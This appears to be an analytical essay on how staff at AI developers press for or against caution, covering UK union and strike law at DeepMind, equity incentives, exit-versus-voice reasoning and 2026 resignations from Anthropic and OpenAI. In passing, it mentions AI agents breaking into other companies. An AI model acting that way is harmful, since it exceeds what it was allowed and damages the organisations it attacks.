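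Winning union recognition would not force Google to discuss military contracts. Compulsory recognition under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. The employer must negotiate but need not agree, and the two sides can add other subjects only if both consent. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks for bargaining on the same three subjects.

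DeepMind relies on this limit to argue that staff can't use recognition to negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on. DeepMind is largely right about what the law compels. But it could still agree to discuss a right to refuse work, and a union that already meets managers about pay would have regular chances to ask for it.

A different union, Prospect, has had more success elsewhere at Google, which agreed in November to let it recruit staff at its UK offices. The agreement came just after unions gained a legal right of access to workplaces. Employers that keep refusing access can be fined up to £500,000, Stan reports. Google said it was complying with the new law and wanted to preserve "direct dialogue" with staff (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). The agreement doesn't cover DeepMind, which is expected to have a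 separate arrangement, according to UA.News' *Google grants Prospect access to 7,000 UK employees*.

### Which strikes British law protects

In Britain, a union can call a lawful strike without being recognised by the employer, but it must first ballot its members. It must also have a "trade dispute" with the employer, wholly or mainly about matters such as employment terms, dismissals or the allocation of work. If the union meets these conditions, the employer can't sue it for calling the strike or fairly dismiss people for taking part. London staff who walked out without a union ballot, as the Baltimore machinists did, would generally have much weaker protection.

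A strike intended mainly to end Google's work for the Pentagon would probably fail the trade-dispute test. A strike over the demand for a right to refuse work would have a better chance. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a union threatened to stop a football broadcast from reaching South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal found no trade dispute, but Lord Denning suggested that there might have been one if staff had asked for a contract term excusing them from such broadcasts. In 2003 the House of Lords accepted that teachers who refused to teach a disruptive pupil had a trade dispute, because they disagreed with their school about what their job required.

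However, the organisers can't make a political demand lawful just by writing it into a contract. In a 1982 shipping case, Lord Cross warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment terms merely by insisting that the employer add suitable clauses. DeepMind's staff would have a stronger case if the strike really was about what individual employees must do, and if Google could settle it by moving objectors to other projects. But a right to be moved might not stop the project, because Google could give the work to someone else.

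A research strike would be partial, since staff would keep doing some of their work. *Dziennikarze BBC poparli strajk w sporze o przymusowe zwolnienia*, a Polish report on a BBC dispute, explains that British unions can ballot separately on "action short of a strike", such as refusing overtime. They must now give ten days' notice of any action, and a successful vote lasts for 12 months. DeepMind's London staff could therefore refuse to improve Gemini with some legal protection if they had a genuine trade dispute, although Google could withhold pay. Colleagues in California who joined them would probably be in an unprotected partial strike. British law also bans most sympathy strikes, so the London staff could not stop work simply to support employees at Anthropic.

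### Why staff may not want a union

Technology workers rarely unionise. Steinhorn cites US government figures showing that 3.7% of people in computer and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with 10% of workers in other industries. She attributes the low rate partly to high pay and share options. A researcher with several million dollars in shares has little need for a union's help in getting a pay rise, and a long strike could reduce the shares' value.

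Trust in a company's leaders also makes a union seem unnecessary. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that staff at Anthropic were more "Dario-pilled", meaning they had more faith in Amodei and his mission than staff elsewhere had in their own leaders. The employee was recruiting for a union, and the description may be unfair to people who have simply judged that Anthropic takes safety seriously. The employee also said that even at Anthropic some people were starting to support organising, partly because they feared control of the company was becoming too concentrated.

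Safety researchers may also worry about striking because a month-long strike would stop their own research on controlling the next model while other companies keep building. Managers who expect a formal dispute may become more guarded. A researcher who can now raise problems directly with a chief scientist could lose more from this than she would gain from a union. A recognised union would also have to represent everyone in its bargaining unit, and they might prefer to bargain over pay.

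These objections apply less to the informal groups that Alexander recommends, which can form quickly and campaign on a single issue. But such a group can't compel a company to negotiate, and it depends on members who are willing to stop work. DeepMind's organisers have chosen the slower route, and hope that staff at the British offices of OpenAI and Anthropic will copy them, Bot Mutiny reports.

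## Why staff pressure can favour or oppose caution

In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless Sam Altman returned. Less than three years later, some OpenAI employees were asking executives to stop development. Whether staff push for or against caution depends largely on what they own, what they believe and which colleagues have already left.

### What staff own

Shares make up much of an AI researcher's pay, so most employees get richer if their company grows quickly. Tender offers have already turned some of that wealth into cash. The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion* reports that OpenAI's shareholders sold $6.6 billion of stock in 2025 at a $500 billion valuation. In February 2026, Anthropic arranged a sale of $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of about $350 billion, open to current and former staff who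 had worked there for at least a year. By June, staff at the two companies had cashed out $14 billion, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026).

Prices kept rising, and in July private trades implied that Anthropic was worth $1.2 trillion and OpenAI $908 billion, though almost nobody would sell Anthropic shares, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its roughly 5,300 employees together reportedly held $232 billion in equity, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. That is an average of $44 million each, though early employees surely own far more than recent ones. OpenAI was also planning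 to list.

Suppose an Anthropic employee owns $44 million in shares and thinks a one-year pause would cut their price by 20%, costing her $8.8 million. If signing a petition raises the chance of a pause by 0.01 percentage points, her signature costs her $880 in expected wealth. A leading researcher whose refusal to work would raise the chance by 10 points would lose an expected $880,000 by refusing, and probably more, because leading researchers tend to own more shares. Ownership therefore discourages strong action by key people much more than it discourages signatures, so it is not very surprising that wealthy owners, including several of Anthropic's co-founders, signed the Pacing the Frontier petition.

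Selling shares weakens the effect, because someone who has moved most of her money into other investments loses less if her employer slows down. The incentive to avoid trouble is probably strongest just before a sale, as at OpenAI in November 2023, when a tender offer was about to close.

Some people have acted against their financial interest. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested. Dario Amodei has repeatedly pledged to give away 80% of his wealth, according to Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026). Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders* puts his holding at about 240.6 million shares, worth $20 billion at the listing price of $83, so he would keep about $4 billion. The pledge makes greed a less likely motive, but a donor who expects the money to do a lot of good still has reason to want a high share price.

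Anthropic also tries to find out what recruits care about. Amodei has reportedly questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. One applicant told Axios that an interviewer asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. The question is easy to prepare for, and some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, so among applicants who want to get rich, it probably screens out only the most candid.

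Shares can give staff formal power too. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's listing documents, that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects directors. Staff could side with the founders against a trust that tried to hold back a profitable model, or with cautious founders against a trust that wanted to go faster. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's core business plan is to get AI to improve itself, known as "closing the loop", and that the company says it will lose to rivals if it doesn't manage this. Staff who own its shares therefore stand to gain financially from the kind of progress that many of them fear most.

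In the same documents, Anthropic warned investors that competition, senior departures or rapid growth could pull it away from its mission (newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*). On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and release, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). It is too early to know whether public shareholders will make that promise harder to keep.

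### What staff believe

Nobody has published a poll of one developer's staff on how fast AI should advance. The nearest substitute is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, which reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The survey asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. When the question was about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. The second outcome is a narrower case of the first and can't be more likely, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but they show that many researchers take the risk seriously.

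The survey also asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current pace and 38% a faster one. About 70% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, so some respondents must have wanted both more safety research and faster progress. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, many of them worked at universities, and they answered long before AI agents started breaking into other companies. Staff at AI developers in 2026 may well have very different opinions.

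Respondents to the survey were told to assume that any change of pace would affect every project equally. In practice, an employee usually has to decide whether her own company should slow down while others continue.

Suppose an employee thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if her company builds the most powerful system first, and a 20% chance if a less careful rival does. Her company has a 60% chance of being first. If it slowed down alone, the risk from its own system would fall to 8%, but its chance of being first would fall to 30%.

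- If her company races, the total risk is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%.
- If it slows down alone, the total risk is 0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 20% = 16.4%.

The employee should oppose her company slowing down alone, even though she would support this to make AI safer if the company had no rivals. But if both companies slowed down, kept their chances of being first and cut their risks to 8% and 16%, the total risk would fall to 11.2%, so she should support a joint slowdown.

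The conclusion depends heavily on how dangerous she thinks the rival is. If she put the rival's risk at 12% instead of 20%, racing and slowing alone would be equally dangerous, and at any lower figure she should want her company to slow down whatever the rival did. Employees hear about a rival's carelessness mostly from colleagues who compete with it, and employees with valuable shares have a reason to believe what they hear. Coxon told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that at Anthropic there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify going ahead.

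He also thought staff at OpenAI and Anthropic kept building for different reasons. In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the risks. He thought people at Anthropic understood the risks well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. If he is right, more evidence of danger might make OpenAI's staff more cautious, while Anthropic's staff would also need evidence that their rivals would slow down.

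### Who has already left

Albert Hirschman argued that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines. They are also the most likely to complain effectively, so their departure weakens the pressure to improve. In his best-known example, the parents who care most about education move their children from a failing public school to a private one, and the public school loses its most demanding critics.

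Suppose 30 of a company's 100 employees put safety first, and 15 of them resign in protest. The share of staff who put safety first falls from 30% to about 18% (15 of 85). If the company fills the empty posts and only one in ten of the new hires puts safety first, the share falls further, to about 17%. The loss may be worse than the drop in share, because the people willing to resign are probably also those who would have signed a petition first, and others may have been waiting for them to sign.

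Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI for their new company in 2021 after disagreeing with OpenAI's executives about how to build AI, Mint reports. They had held senior research, safety and policy jobs at OpenAI. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman two years later, they were not there to support it or to offer staff another set of leaders, and the directors had to approach them at a rival company. Nobody can know which side they would have taken if they had stayed.

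The people who left OpenAI founded a company where cautious researchers could work. By rough estimates, its staff were three times as likely as OpenAI's to sign the Pacing the Frontier petition. The company made it easier for others to leave OpenAI, but it also gave OpenAI a strong competitor, and fear of competitors is now one of the main reasons people at both companies give for not slowing down.

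The departures of 2024 fit Hirschman's argument better. In May, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, and it disbanded the team they had led. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", then joined Anthropic. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who worked on alignment, followed him there in August. That month Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in the spring, told Fortune that about 30 people there had once worked on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. He said the others had given up one by one, without coordinating.

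Hiring diluted the influence of OpenAI's safety researchers about as much as resignations did. The company grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 by September 2024. Thirty safety researchers would have been 3.9% of the earlier workforce. Hiring alone would have cut their share to 1.8%, and the resignations roughly halved it again, to 0.9%. To preserve its influence in a company that doubles in size, a group therefore has to affect whom the company hires as well as keep its own members from leaving.

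The people who left gained a different kind of influence. Most signers of the right-to-warn letter were former employees, and Kokotajlo's refusal to sign his exit papers helped free hundreds of others to speak. Concern about safety also persisted inside OpenAI. By 2026 its researchers were challenging executives more openly than before, probably because its models had become more dangerous and people hired later had become worried too. Hirschman's argument explains why departures can weaken a group, but new events can persuade the people who remain.

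### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, four months after joining. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing to build AI that could improve itself, and said he was leaving the industry. According to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), he wanted developers to coordinate and suggested that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". His resignation post had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Axios.

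His financial sacrifice made him more believable, because he could no longer gain from a rise in Anthropic's shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI just as harshly. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, so his resignation is not evidence that Anthropic had broken its own rules. It was mainly an insider's warning that pressure to race would lead the company to cut corners later.

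Earlier resignations had drawn attention without the same effect. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", but did not say exactly why he was leaving. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its advertising plans. Coxon made a simpler accusation, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

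According to The Irish Times, an Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public", and a colleague wrote that Coxon had said what they had all been saying. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and as saying that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

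People at other companies followed. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch, then still at Google DeepMind, wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all". Josh Engels, who had left DeepMind in August, warned that nobody knew how to make AI safe enough to improve itself, according to The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?*. That week Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that David Robinson resigned from OpenAI about three weeks later and criticised its attitude to risk.

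Many of these people had been worried since at least July, and some would have spoken up anyway. Coxon probably made it feel safer to do so. An OpenAI researcher who agreed with him could now see that a senior researcher at Anthropic had said the same thing and kept his job. Hirschman himself came to think that departures could encourage protest. In a 1993 article, he described how the flight of thousands of East Germans in 1989 helped prompt street protests by those who stayed.

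### Quitting or staying

Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger but made opposite choices, and safety-minded AI staff have argued ever since about who was right.

Whether a resignation favours caution depends on the employee's job. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so when he left, Anthropic lost some of its ability to compete on capabilities but none of its safety research. If Hubinger left, Anthropic might build the same models with less understanding of whether they were safe. The 2024 departures from OpenAI were damaging because most of the people who left had been trying to make its models safer.

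Employees who want to stay at AI companies can point to results. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Staff also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI told Curi that its positions came mainly from what it was seeing in its own technology. Executives also had to respond to a public backlash, so staff can't claim all the credit, but former employees would have found it much harder to influence those decisions.

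Employees who stay risk dismissal, which happened to the three OpenAI safety researchers that same week. A less obvious risk is losing influence. Hirschman described officials in Lyndon Johnson's government who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in their jobs. Colleagues came to expect their objections and discounted them, while the officials could tell themselves that the war would go even worse without them. An AI researcher who objects to every launch and then helps with it may end up in the same position. One protection is to decide in advance what would make her leave, and to tell a few colleagues.

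Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities*, considered a middle course in which employees refuse to do harmful work until the company fires them. The public might then see a company punishing someone for caution. One participant doubted that most companies would fire the employee, because managers could sideline them instead and avoid creating a martyr. The same participant expected a loud resignation like Coxon's to be more effective.

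Employees can also threaten to quit unless they get something specific, as Astral Codex Ten suggests, but this works only a few times. Alex Turner observed in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that even a chief scientist can't keep getting what he wants this way.

Leaving is hard to reverse, which favours staying when an employee is unsure, since she can still resign later. But she loses leverage by waiting if AI takes over her work, and leaving gets harder as she makes friends at the company.

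### What former employees can still do

A researcher who leaves an AI developer would still suffer from a catastrophe it caused, along with everyone else. Hirschman argued that when people can't escape what an organisation does, they still have an interest in improving it after they leave, so they have to choose between speaking from inside and speaking from outside.

Former employees can't see new test results, their knowledge goes out of date within months, and confidentiality agreements cover much of what they know. They are most useful on questions where old knowledge is still good, such as what a company promised when it hired them.

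In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees used that kind of knowledge in court. Elon Musk's lawsuit was challenging OpenAI's plan to restructure so that its non-profit would give up control of the business. The former employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, asked to file an amicus brief. They argued that the non-profit's control was central to OpenAI's mission, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly told staff so, and that people had joined and stayed partly because of it. They wrote that giving up that control would break a promise to employees, donors and the public. OpenAI replied that the non-profit would remain.

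On 5 May, less than four weeks after the former employees filed their brief, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all. It attributed the change to discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Unlike the former employees, the attorneys general could block the restructuring, so the brief was at most a small part of the reason. The brief did give the public sworn or signed accounts of what OpenAI had told its staff, which outsiders could not have supplied.

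Rosie Campbell was one of the 12. She had signed the letter that told the non-profit's directors to resign, and 17 months later she asked a court to keep the non-profit in charge.
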